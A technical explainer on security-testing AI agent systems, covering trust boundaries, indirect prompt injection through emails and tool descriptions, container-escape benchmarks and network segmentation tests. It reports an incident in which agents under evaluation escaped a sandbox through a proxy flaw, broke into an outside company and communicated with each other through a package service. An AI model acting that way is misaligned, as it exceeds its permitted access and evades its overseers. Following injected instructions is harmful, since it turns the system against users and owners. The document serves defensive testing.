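# Security evaluation of AI systems built from several components: networks, containers, trust boundaries and hostile inputs

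## What is tested when an AI system has several components

Testers evaluate the security of an AI system by finding out what an attacker could make it do and how far into it the attacker could get. Besides a language model, the system usually includes a program that writes the model's input and acts on its output, document stores, tools that send email or change records, a place to run code, and the passwords and keys that these parts need. Each part that runs separately is a component. Testers examine the components, the connections between them and the material that comes in from outside.

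### An example system

The running example is an assistant that a company gives to its customer-support staff. Employees type requests into a web page. The assistant searches company documents and customers' emails, sends replies, updates support tickets and writes short programs to analyse data. It has eight components.

| Component | What it does | What it may connect to |
|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Shows the chat page, checks who the employee is, passes requests on | Orchestrator |
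| Orchestrator | Assembles the model's input, reads its output, has the requested tool calls carried out | Model server, document index, tool gateway |
| Model server | Runs the language model: text in, text out | Nothing; it only answers |
| Document index | Holds company documents and customers' emails in searchable form | Nothing; it only answers |
| Tool gateway | Sends email, changes tickets, starts programs in the code sandbox | Code sandbox, secrets store, email and ticket services |
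| Code sandbox | Runs the programs that the model writes | Package proxy |
| Package proxy | Fetches software libraries | Public library sites on the internet |
| Secrets store | Keeps passwords and keys | Nothing; it only answers the tool gateway |

The orchestrator and the model together form an agent, meaning a language model run in a loop by a program that lets it call tools and act on the results. Suppose an employee asks for a chart of this week's complaints. The orchestrator fetches the customers' emails from the document index and adds them to the model's input. The model returns a short program, the tool gateway starts it in the code sandbox, and the sandbox gets a charting library through the package proxy. To handle this harmless request, the system has put text written by strangers into the model's input and run a program that no employee has read on the company's machines.

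### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Sending hostile text straight to the model server and counting the harmful replies tests only one of the system's eight components. It does not show whether the tool gateway carries out harmful calls that the model proposes, or whether a program in the code sandbox can reach the secrets store, a risk that hardly depends on the model.

After years of attacking Microsoft's own products, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks that work on a model may not work on the production system around it. They also found that testers who ignore the databases, input filters and cloud resources will probably miss weaknesses that real attackers can use. In one of their operations, private user data left a system because text from outside had become code that the system executed,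 which cannot happen in a model on its own.

A model may also lack the information it needs to judge whether an action is safe. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives phishing as an example. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the page it links to, which the model never sees. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to hostile inputs. But the example assistant has the same limitation, because the model cannot tell whether an address belongs to a customer, while the tool gateway can look it up.

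The surrounding program also affects how often the model itself goes wrong. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that uses variable names to lead coding agents to write insecure programs. With OpenCode as the orchestrator, Gemma-4-31B wrote the intended weakness in 75.0% of attempts, compared with 30.0% with Claude Code and 11.8% with Codex. Part of such a gap can come from output that the researchers could not analyse. For another model under Codex, the rate was 11.0% of all attempts but 55.0% of the analysable ones.

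*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus model on a software project with malicious setup instructions, keeping the instructions byte-identical and changing only the orchestrator. The model detected the attack in 10 of 10 runs under Claude Code and 9 of 30 under Copilot CLI. Claude Code pauses before it executes anything, which gives the model a chance to respond to signs of an attack. On a variant of the attack, Copilot CLI did better because its prompt put more emphasis on security. *ClawSafety* (2026) found a smaller difference, with attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeding 40.0% of the time under one orchestrator and 48.6% under another.

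The model also matters, sometimes more than the rest of the system. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports tests of 18 models in nine frameworks for building orchestrators, using tools whose descriptions contained hostile instructions. When results were pooled across models, the frameworks had similar attack success rates. For individual models, the gap between the best and worst framework had a median of 10.2 percentage points, ranging from zero for two models to 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 8 of 530 cases. A score from testing the model alone is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between models, but it is a poor predictor of how the assembled system will behave.

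### Four kinds of test

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and allows only listed connections between them. In the example, the code sandbox may connect only to the package proxy. To learn how much of the system an intruder in the sandbox could reach, a tester runs a program there that tries every other address. Security engineers call an intruder's progress from one component to another lateral movement.

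A container is a process with its own view of files, processes and the network. It still shares the host machine's kernel, which is the core of the operating system and controls hardware, memory and permissions. The code sandbox is a container, so testing checks whether a program inside it can gain access to the host, which is called a container escape.

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties with different privileges or trustworthiness. Testers list these boundaries before they start. One lies between the orchestrator, which forwards text that the model wrote, and the tool gateway, which has the authority to send email. They test whether the gateway checks each request against the rights of the employee it was made for. A gateway that skips this check is a confused deputy, a component with legitimate privileges that someone without those privileges can exploit.

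In red-teaming of inputs, people or programs attack the system with hostile text, files or web pages. Much of this is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, such as the customer's email in the example. In that example, the test shows whether someone who can only write to the company can make the assistant send out a confidential document. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve a stated outcome like this one.

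A real attack can cross from one of these areas into another. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) therefore combines conventional platform threats, attacks on machine learning and attacks through conversation in a single model of a healthcare system.

### Three attackers

Whether a control is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they already control and what they want. Three attackers account for most of the threats to the example assistant.

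The outsider can only send inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes the person who types into the system directly from the content provider, who plants text where the agent will later read it and need not be a user.

The intruder already controls one component, perhaps through a stolen password or a tampered software library. The survey lists supply-chain attackers and compromised outside services among the possibilities. Network security testing has long considered this kind of attacker. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a 2008 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has testers start from inside the network, as an insider or someone who has already broken through the outer defences.

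An evaluator can also treat the model itself as untrusted, though researchers differ on how far to take this. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) assumes an agent that is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it intends no harm but may mistake planted text for instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) places the tools and the program that runs the agent inside the trust boundary. It places the language model outside, as a parser and planner whose output an attacker may have influenced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning, so the agent may misunderstand the task, obey an injected instruction or attempt any other action. A harsher test gives the model a command line and instructs it to break out of the environment it runs in.

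Which components a study trusts limits what its findings can support. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) treats the host operating system, the core of the agent software and the system that runs the model as trusted, so its findings do not apply to an attacker who controls the model server.

An experiment by Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, makes the difference concrete. Yin built a small agent and attacked it with 30 malicious scenarios in 12 variants each. One defence was a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content. Another was a gate that refused high-risk actions unless the platform itself had recorded the user's confirmation. Both brought the attack success rate to zero. Behind the gate, though, the model still proposed the dangerous action in 49.7% of attack cases, and the gate stopped every one. Under the prompt it proposed the action in 21.9% of cases, without the details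 needed to carry it out, and nothing stood ready to stop a complete proposal. (The prompt also kept the agent from finishing any of 20 legitimate tasks.)

Both controls held against the outsider. The prompt gives no protection against an untrusted model, because it works only if the model obeys it, but the gate still holds. The gate fails as well if an intruder can write to the platform's records. Yin cites published figures for a related defence, which let through no attacks when the records were intact and 8.8% when a tenth of the confirmations were forged. The experiment is small, and Yin wrote the defences and most of the attacks. The prompt also withstood seven rounds of adaptive attack, so it remains a prediction that it would eventually fail under stronger attacks.

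Network rules also stop some attackers and not others. Suppose that only the tool gateway may connect to the secrets store. This rule keeps an intruder in the code sandbox from reaching the store, but an intruder in the gateway already has the connection. The rule also doesn't stop an outsider whose email induces the gateway to misuse a key, because the gateway makes the permitted connection on the outsider's behalf.

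The measured rate of unsafe outcomes also depends on what the attacker already controls. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on realistic office tasks. Hostile text in outside content led to an unsafe outcome in 9% of tasks on average, compared with 62% when the attacker had already tampered with an add-on that the agent used. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the tasks differed between the two settings and another language model did the scoring. Still, a company that tested only for hostile text would have missed the much higher rate.

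### Reviewing, testing and estimating

An evaluator can review a configuration, test a control, or estimate how often the control fails. For a code sandbox, the evaluator reviews the configuration by reading the firewall rules and finding, for example, that they permit only one destination. The evaluator tests the control by starting a program in the sandbox and trying to connect to a different destination. Estimating how often the control fails requires varied attempts, and many more of them than a test.

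In its 2008 manual, NIST calls the review "examination" and notes that good documents do not prove that anyone has implemented the controls properly. Testing gives a more accurate picture, but it can disrupt a running system. Testers also have limited time, unlike attackers, so testing is less likely than review to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. For example, anyone reading the firewall rules would easily spot a temporary rule that nobody removed, while a tester would find it only by happening to try the address it covers.

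Testers need to estimate a failure rate when a component's behaviour varies. A firewall normally treats the same connection the same way each time, so one attempt is enough to test that case until someone changes the rules. A language model can respond differently to the same text, and an attacker can reword the text at will. If a control fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

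By this rule, attacks like Yin's, which failed in all 360 cases, could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.8%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent attempts and Yin's were variations on 30 scenarios. The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will change the attacks.

### The form of a useful result

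To be useful to an engineer, a test result needs to specify who the attacker was, where they started, how much effort they spent, and what they did or did not reach, rather than just that "the code sandbox passed". For example, a tester with an ordinary account in the code sandbox, working for two days, read the document index but opened no connection to the secrets store. An engineer can then fix the access to the index, and another tester can repeat the attempt afterwards.

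*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the University of Oxford, tests whether language models can break out of a container. The model has a command line inside the container and is told to get out. It has five attempts at each of 18 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that models process) per attempt, and succeeds if it reads a particular file on the host. Nobody monitors the attempts, and attacks on the virtual machine around the experiment are out of scope. On tasks at the third of five difficulty levels, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time (95% confidence interval 26% to 56%). No model succeeded at the two hardest levels.

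The researchers had planted a known weakness in every task, so these figures measure the models' skill and provide little evidence about the security of a well-configured container. The figures were also out of date within months, when the team ran newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt and Claude Mythos Preview saturated the public tasks. A reader who had noted the earlier zero scores without the model and token budget would have been misled about containers.

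Evaluators also need to check how a model succeeded. During development, the team found four unintended escape routes, some of them through default passwords in the virtual machine, and they read the transcripts of successful runs to check that the model had crossed the boundary under test. UK AISI sees these routes as a warning that even security-conscious teams can leave gaps in container setups.

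Microsoft's red team records its findings in a similar way, listing the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the impact and working backwards to the paths that could produce it. The record has no separate entry for effort, but one is worth adding, especially when the attempt failed.

### Where the methods come from

Penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, predates these systems. NIST's 2008 manual replaced an earlier guideline on testing networks. Guidance on containers appeared as businesses adopted them. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) announced the institute's guide to the subject, and a companion NIST report, *Security Assurance for Linux Containers*, described containers as entering production only slowly.

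Before zero-trust design, many organisations guarded the edge of their network and gave anyone inside it broad access, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its place on the network, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into official American guidance. Under it, designers assume that an attacker is already present and that no component should be trusted because of its position. The guidance describes a policy decision point, which judges each request, and a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks it, and recommends moving both closer to whatever they protect.

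Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018 to look for traditional security weaknesses and for inputs that fool older machine-learning models. The team's scope grew once products began to connect language models to tools and databases. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* cover both single agents and groups of agents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) urges designers to treat the model as a component of a security-critical system and never as its security boundary. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* uses zero-trust terms to describe a design in which the model may propose a payment or an email, but a decision point outside the model determines whether it happens. In the example assistant, the tool gateway should make that decision.

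## Listing the trust boundaries and writing a test for each

Before testers attack a system, they need a list of its trust boundaries and a statement of what must never happen at each one. Security engineers call this work threat modelling, and Microsoft has had written methods for it since 1999. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a method with four steps: draw the system, list the threats, decide what to do about each, and check the work. Evaluators follow much the same steps as developers but finish with tests instead of repairs.

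### From a diagram to a test

The evaluator starts with a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, external entities are people and systems outside the owner's control, and arrows show data moving between them. In the example assistant, the tool gateway is a process, the document index is a data store and a customer is an external entity. According to Shostack, a typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements.

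The diagram has to match the running system, which may differ from the design documents. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists what to look for, including how the system assembles prompts, which outside sources it takes in, which tools it can call, and where a person must approve an action. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. In the example, the orchestrator assembles the prompt, so a diagram that shows the orchestrator as a single box hides that boundary.

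Next, the evaluator marks every arrow whose two ends differ in privilege or trustworthiness and records what crosses it. Here are three boundaries from the example.

| Boundary | Data | Commands | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document to model | Passages from company documents and customers' emails | None intended, though the model may treat any sentence as one | None, unless somebody saved a password in a document |
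| Model output to tool gateway | Addresses, message texts, ticket numbers | Tool calls | The employee's identity, which the orchestrator attaches |
| Code sandbox to package proxy | Names of libraries going out, library files coming in | Download requests | A read-only access token, if the proxy requires one |

Filling in the last column can expose a mistake before any test has run. For instance, if the model can write the employee's identity into a tool call, the gateway's check of that identity gives no protection.

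For each boundary, the evaluator then writes down an outcome that must never occur, in terms specific enough to test. An example is "The assistant never emails one customer text from another customer's ticket." A tester can check this by putting a unique string in one ticket and searching the mail sent to other customers for it, whereas "the assistant protects customer data" is too vague to test. The tester can also run the test once on a copy of the system with the control switched off. If the forbidden outcome still doesn't appear, the test may be unable to detect a failure, and a pass would be weak evidence that the control works.

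### STRIDE and language models

Many engineers use STRIDE, an acronym for six types of threat, to come up with forbidden outcomes. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

| Threat | Meaning | In the example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger logs in as an employee |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder rewrites a document in the index |
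| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | An employee denies requesting an email, and no record settles it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to someone with no right to it | A program in the code sandbox reads the secrets store |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Enormous attachments tie up the model server |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A customer gets the tool gateway to change a ticket |

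Engineers ask which of the six threats could affect each element of the diagram. Shostack recommends this method for people who are not security experts, many of whom could not use the advice to "think like an attacker". He does not claim that the list suits everyone, because it reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates.

A hostile email to the example assistant does harm when the model follows an instruction in it, and this attack fits the list badly. There is no spoofing, because the customer writes under their own name, and no tampering in the usual sense, because nobody has altered the email since it arrived. An engineer could file the attack under elevation of privilege, because the customer gains the use of the assistant's tools, but someone looking for false identities and altered records might miss it.

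Researchers have adapted the list in different ways. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, keeps the six types and reinterprets each one. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to AI, on the grounds that traditional frameworks do not capture prompt injection well. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source code audit of agent software, splits tampering by whether hostile data enters where the software builds the prompt or where it dispatches tool calls. A different component guards each place.

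Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three published methods on a real company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The method built on STRIDE lists did not identify prompt injection as a threat. The other two found it in all four of the AI-assisted processes examined. None of the three identified a threat concerning the software supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, or excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than is safe. Those omissions affect two of the example's boundaries, between the model's output and the tool gateway and between the sandbox and the package proxy. The study covered only one system, and the researchers matched threats to categories conservatively, so looser matching might have filled some of the gaps. Even so, an evaluator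 shouldn't assume that any one of these methods gives a complete list of threats.

The fit is poor because a language model has no equivalent of a database's parameterised query. Such a query sends the command and the values to put into it separately, so the database never interprets a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, so no parser can separate the two. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to their own instructions, but these measures only make an attack harder and do not enforce a boundary. David C therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends fixed checks, outside the model, on what the system can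 do.

The article also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the example assistant from consulting internal documents after opening a customer's email, which is much of what the company wants it to do. Most owners would probably allow exceptions, and each exception needs a test.

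### Three boundaries in the example

At the boundary between a retrieved document and the model, the attacker is an outsider who can only send email to the company. The forbidden outcome is that text in a customer's email causes an action the employee did not request, such as sending out a confidential document. The tester works on a copy of the system whose outgoing mail goes to a test mailbox. They store an email containing a planted instruction, put a unique string in a confidential document, and use an employee's account to ask for a summary of the week's complaints. If the string turns up in the test mailbox, the system has failed. The tester repeats the request with many different emails and counts the failures.

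The evidence to keep is the model's full input and output, the source of each retrieved passage, the tool calls the model proposed, the calls the system carried out, and the versions of the model and the orchestrator. The input is easy to overlook, but it shows whether the planted email reached the model. If the search did not retrieve the email, the attempt is no evidence that the boundary held.

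The next boundary is between the model's output and the tool gateway, and the tester can test it without the model. The safe assumption is that the attacker controls everything the model writes, so the tester writes the tool calls by hand and submits them the way the orchestrator would. The gateway must never carry out a call that the employee behind the request has no right to make. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires authentication, authorization and validation for every flow that crosses a trust boundary. The tester submits one call for each requirement, using the account of an employee who handles only delivery complaints: a call whose text names a different employee, a call to change a billing ticket, and a call with a malformed address. The tester also submits a call that this employee is entitled to make, which should succeed.

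As with a firewall, one attempt per case is normally enough. The tester records each call as the gateway received it, the identity the gateway checked, the source of that identity, and the decision. They also record the state of the ticket and the mailbox afterwards, because an error message does not prove that nothing changed. A gateway can pass all of these cases and still send a confidential passage to a customer if the employee is allowed to email that customer. The earlier test would catch this because it checks the email's contents.

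The attacker at the boundary between the code sandbox and the package proxy is a program already running in the sandbox. It must be able to get permitted libraries from the proxy and nothing else. It must not be able to use the proxy to reach other addresses, change the proxy's settings, or leave data for another sandbox to collect. From inside the sandbox, the tester downloads a permitted library, requests an address that the proxy should refuse, calls the proxy's administrative functions, and tries to store a file that a second sandbox can read. The tester then checks what the proxy's own machine can connect to. To confirm the results, the tester examines the proxy's log, the firewall records on both sides of the proxy, and the log of an outside server that the tester controls. The outside server should have received nothing.

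An incident in July 2026 shows why it is worth testing from the proxy's side too. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that the agents were allowed to use the internet only to install software packages through a proxy, and that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that proxy. Tests written in advance would probably have missed the flaw, but they could have included a check of how far someone in control of the proxy could get.

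The software company GitLab draws the same lesson in its Japanese-language article *サンドボックスの閉鎖性は、AIエージェントが到達できる範囲で決まる*. An allowlist permits the destinations on it and refuses all others. If a program can take over one of those destinations, it also gains access to whatever that destination can reach. GitLab advises owners to block requests that a program fetching libraries never needs to make, and to limit the proxy's outgoing connections to the library sites it serves. It also advises them to protect the proxy as if it were exposed to the internet, and to learn what its normal traffic looks like, which is mostly short connections and small downloads that nearly always succeed.

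### Checking the restrictions before an agent starts

Test results for a sandbox can go out of date as soon as someone rebuilds it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) at the company Accomplish AI repeat their checks on every new sandbox before an agent starts work in it. They studied how well coding agents work under the kind of restrictions that businesses impose. They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction.

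At the loosest level, the agent has full administrator rights, an open network and a writable file system. The middle level takes away only the administrator rights. The strictest level adds these limits:

- All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that refuses every domain outside an allowlist of 205, and a firewall rejects connections that try to bypass it.
- The agent can write only to its workspace, temporary folders and its own settings and cache folders. It can still read everything, so this rule prevents tampering but does nothing for confidentiality.
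- The agent runs as an ordinary user and has no way to regain administrator rights, and neither do the programs that it starts.

Three kinds of probe check these limits. Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation and confirm that the system refuses it. Adversarial probes try to get round the restriction, for example by starting a second program to see whether it inherits the limits, or by connecting to a numeric address when the rule concerns domain names. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still succeed. Without them, a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass every network check. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the sandbox, record an infrastructure error and start again with a new one, so no agent runs under weaker restrictions than intended. They also remove the probes' files before the agent starts.

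The same arrangement would suit the example assistant's code sandbox, but it has limits. The probes confirm that the configured restrictions are active, but those restrictions may still be poorly chosen. Davidovich and colleagues say they measured how much the restrictions reduce performance, but not how well they protect. The allowlist, which they adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, includes GitHub and broad parts of Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It leaves out Hugging Face, but the researchers' own solution to one task downloaded the same model files from an Amazon storage address. An evaluator who wants to keep particular data in or out therefore has to test whether that data can get through, as well as which destinations can be reached.

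All 12 agents did worse and cost more to run under the strictest level. Task success fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest loss, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. But Grok 4.5's average cost per task rose by 167.3%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something the policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full set of restrictions. Most of the drop came from 32 tasks where the benchmark's own reference solution no longer worked under the policy. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the remaining 50 barely changed. An owner can therefore replay known solutions under a planned policy to see roughly which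 tasks it will disrupt before running any agents. This also matters for security, because someone will want to remove a restriction that keeps breaking legitimate work.

The study also shows how easily a test can give the wrong result. In one task, agents had to build a database program, and the original checker gave every attempt under the strictest policy a zero because it searched only a folder where agents could no longer write. Once the researchers made it search the workspace too, 80.6% of attempts passed. The opposite error occurred in a task that required agents to download a dataset and count its tokens. Thirteen attempts passed by submitting the right number even though the policy blocked the download. Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether anything crossed the boundary, so testers need records from the boundary itself.

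Those records need a baseline, because agents doing legitimate work also run into refusals. Under the strictest policy, a third of the attempts with complete records contained at least one blocked action, and those that ran into the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals each. Some of these refusals probably came from package installers retrying automatically. David C suggests that failed tool calls can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it, but staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every refusal.

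### Boundaries that nobody drew

The procedure's main weakness is that a boundary missing from the diagram never gets a test. Shostack listed this among the open problems in 2008, asking whether a threat model includes every trust boundary and entry point in the code. The example assistant's diagram has such a gap, because the document index holds customers' emails but none of the eight components puts them there. Some program must read the company's mailbox, open the attachments and write to the index. That program handles files from strangers and holds the mailbox password, but it has no test.

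Threat-modelling conventions can also create gaps. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, drew eight trust boundaries, treated the flows across them as possible attack paths and assumed that the flows inside each one were secure. This keeps the analysis manageable, but when an evaluator places two components in the same zone, the connection between them goes untested, even though an intruder in one could use it to attack the other.

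A diagram may also show a connection but label only one of its uses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents used the package service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, about two months before the breach. An arrow labelled "fetches libraries" would not have prompted anyone to test whether agents could communicate through the service.

The evaluator can find connections missing from the diagram most directly by comparing it with several weeks of network traffic records. For each connection without an arrow, the owner either adds it to the diagram or blocks it. The records cover only that period, so they can miss a job that runs once a year and any route that only an attacker would take. Someone also has to read the records and act on them. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according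 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Component inventories help to find parts that people have forgotten. Existing tools can extract a data-flow diagram from source code, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose extending them to read lists of software dependencies and the files that define containers. *Checking Security Compliance between Models and Code* (2021) compares a finished diagram with the program. In tests on open-source Java projects, information from the design cut the false alarms of a data-flow analyser by up to 62%. Tools like these work from what is in the code, so they would have trouble with a flow that arises only at run time, when a model copies text from one tool's result into another tool's input. Automation that starts from a diagram, as *ASTRIDE* does, can't analyse a component that the diagram omits.

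Outside reviewers don't share the builders' assumptions, though there is little evidence of how much they find. After Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues showed their results to seven members of the company's development team, one wrote that the team alone would not have caught data leaking through cloud services. Reviewers also need a good diagram. In an experiment reported in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024), participants analysed a system's security significantly better with a diagram than without one. But the diagrams had no way to show that a protection was absent, so a reader could not tell a missing check from one that nobody had looked for. Writing "no authentication here" beside an arrow fixes this and takes almost no effort.

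An allowlist also helps find forgotten connections. If the network refuses every connection that is not on the list, a forgotten one stops working, and whoever depends on it will ask for it to be added. But an allowlist does not reveal or prevent unexpected uses of a permitted connection. OpenAI's agents, for example, communicated through a package service they were allowed to reach.

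## Testing network segmentation

An intruder who takes over one component can attack the others only through connections the network allows. To test segmentation, testers check that the network blocks every connection the owner hasn't approved, and work out how far an intruder could get through the approved ones.

### How a network restricts connections

A firewall rule usually names a source address, a destination address and a port, a number that identifies which program on the destination machine a connection is for. One rule might let the orchestrator connect to the model server on port 8000, and a final rule would refuse everything that no earlier rule permits. Most firewalls track the connections they have let through and allow the replies, so the model server can answer the orchestrator without being able to open a connection of its own.

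Many companies run their components on Kubernetes, which starts containers on a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts or moves them as needed. It runs containers in pods, sets of one or more containers that share a network address. By default, every pod can connect to every other pod in the cluster. The owner can restrict this with network policies, which select pods by label and list the connections those pods may open or accept. Kubernetes relies on a separate network plugin to enforce these policies, and they have no effect if the plugin doesn't support them.

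A component can also connect to a proxy, which checks the request and opens a second connection to the destination. The proxy can filter on details that an address rule does not cover, such as the name of a site or the type of request. But it controls only the traffic that passes through it, so the network has to block every direct route.

Rules that list numeric addresses work badly for services on the internet. Programs look up the current address of a service by name in the domain name system (DNS), and the provider can change that address at any time. A rule that permits only the old address then blocks the service, and may permit traffic to whoever uses that address next. The owner could permit the provider's whole range of addresses, but this would include machines rented to other customers, who could include an attacker.

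### A reference architecture for agents

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a way to run agents on Kubernetes that assumes an attacker fully controls the agent. The network blocks all connections to and from agents and code sandboxes unless a policy permits them. An agent can connect only to the cluster's DNS service, a gateway to its tools, and the one outside address where the model runs. It has no route to the interface that controls the cluster. Sandboxes typically have no outside connections. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve the access, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it.

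The policy identifies the model by domain name, which requires a plugin such as Cilium. Cilium follows the agent's DNS lookups and permits connections to the addresses that currently belong to the listed name. According to Podala Narasimha, Microsoft's Kubernetes service offers name-based rules as a paid add-on, and Google's limits each name to 50 addresses. Amazon's built-in network policies don't support names, so the owner has to install Cilium or force the traffic through a proxy. A company that moves its agents to another provider should therefore test the rule again, because a different mechanism may be enforcing it.

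Nobody has yet shown that the architecture works. Podala Narasimha reports no attack success rates, no measurements of cost or delay, and no red-team exercise. The evaluation consists of a table that matches threats to controls and four attacks worked through on paper. One of the proposed experiments would test whether a particular control prevents the harm by itself when the controls before it are switched off. This test would be useful for any system with several layers of defence.

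Two ways for data to leave the cluster would need particular attention in such a test. The model's address has to stay open, so any confidential text in the agent's input goes to the company that runs the model, as Podala Narasimha acknowledges. The sample policy also lets an agent look up any name, and the cluster's DNS service forwards lookups to outside servers. The rule that limits the agent to one named destination doesn't cover these lookups.

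### Counting connections in the example assistant

Each of the example assistant's eight components could in principle open a connection to any of the other seven, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. The design permits seven of these connections:

- the web front end may connect to the orchestrator;
- the orchestrator may connect to the model server, the document index and the tool gateway;
- the tool gateway may connect to the code sandbox and the secrets store;
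- the code sandbox may connect to the package proxy.

For the other 49 pairs, the test should confirm that the connection is refused. An intruder can also follow a chain of permitted connections, such as from the orchestrator through the tool gateway to the secrets store, if they can take over each component along the way. The table counts both direct connections and chains.

| Starting component | Direct connections | Components reachable directly or through a chain | Refusals to test |
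|---|---|---|---|
| Web front end | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Orchestrator | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Tool gateway | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Code sandbox | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Model server | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Document index | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Package proxy | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Secrets store | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **7** | **17** | **49** |

The package proxy also has a connection to the internet. Adding it raises the number of direct connections by only one, to eight. But five components can now reach the internet directly or through a chain: the proxy, the code sandbox, the tool gateway, the orchestrator and the front end. That brings the number of reachable pairs from 17 to 22. (The tool gateway's connections to the email and ticket services are not in this count. They give it another way to send data out of the company.)

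These figures assume that an intruder can move only in the direction in which components open connections. But replies travel the other way, and a malicious reply can sometimes take over the program that receives it. For instance, a tampered software library reaches the code sandbox as a reply from the package proxy. If an intruder could use every connection in both directions, all 56 pairs would be reachable, because the seven permitted connections link all eight components.

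To check that the 49 forbidden connections are refused, the tester has to try them from inside each component, or from an exact copy with the same labels. Kubernetes policies select pods by label, so a test from the tester's own pod may be subject to different rules.

A failed connection doesn't prove that the network blocked it, because the target may not have had a program listening on that port. The code sandbox normally accepts connections only from the tool gateway, on one port, so an attempt on any other port would fail even without a network policy. The tester therefore starts a listening program on the target, confirms from the target machine that it answers, and then tries to reach it from the component under test. The tester should also try several ports, including unintended ones between the seven pairs of components that are permitted to connect, and confirm that the permitted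 connections still work.

### Measuring segmentation

A large company may have thousands of machines, so engineers look for figures that summarise the whole network. The simplest is the share of pairs of machines that are allowed to connect directly. In the example, this is 7 out of 56, or 12.5%.

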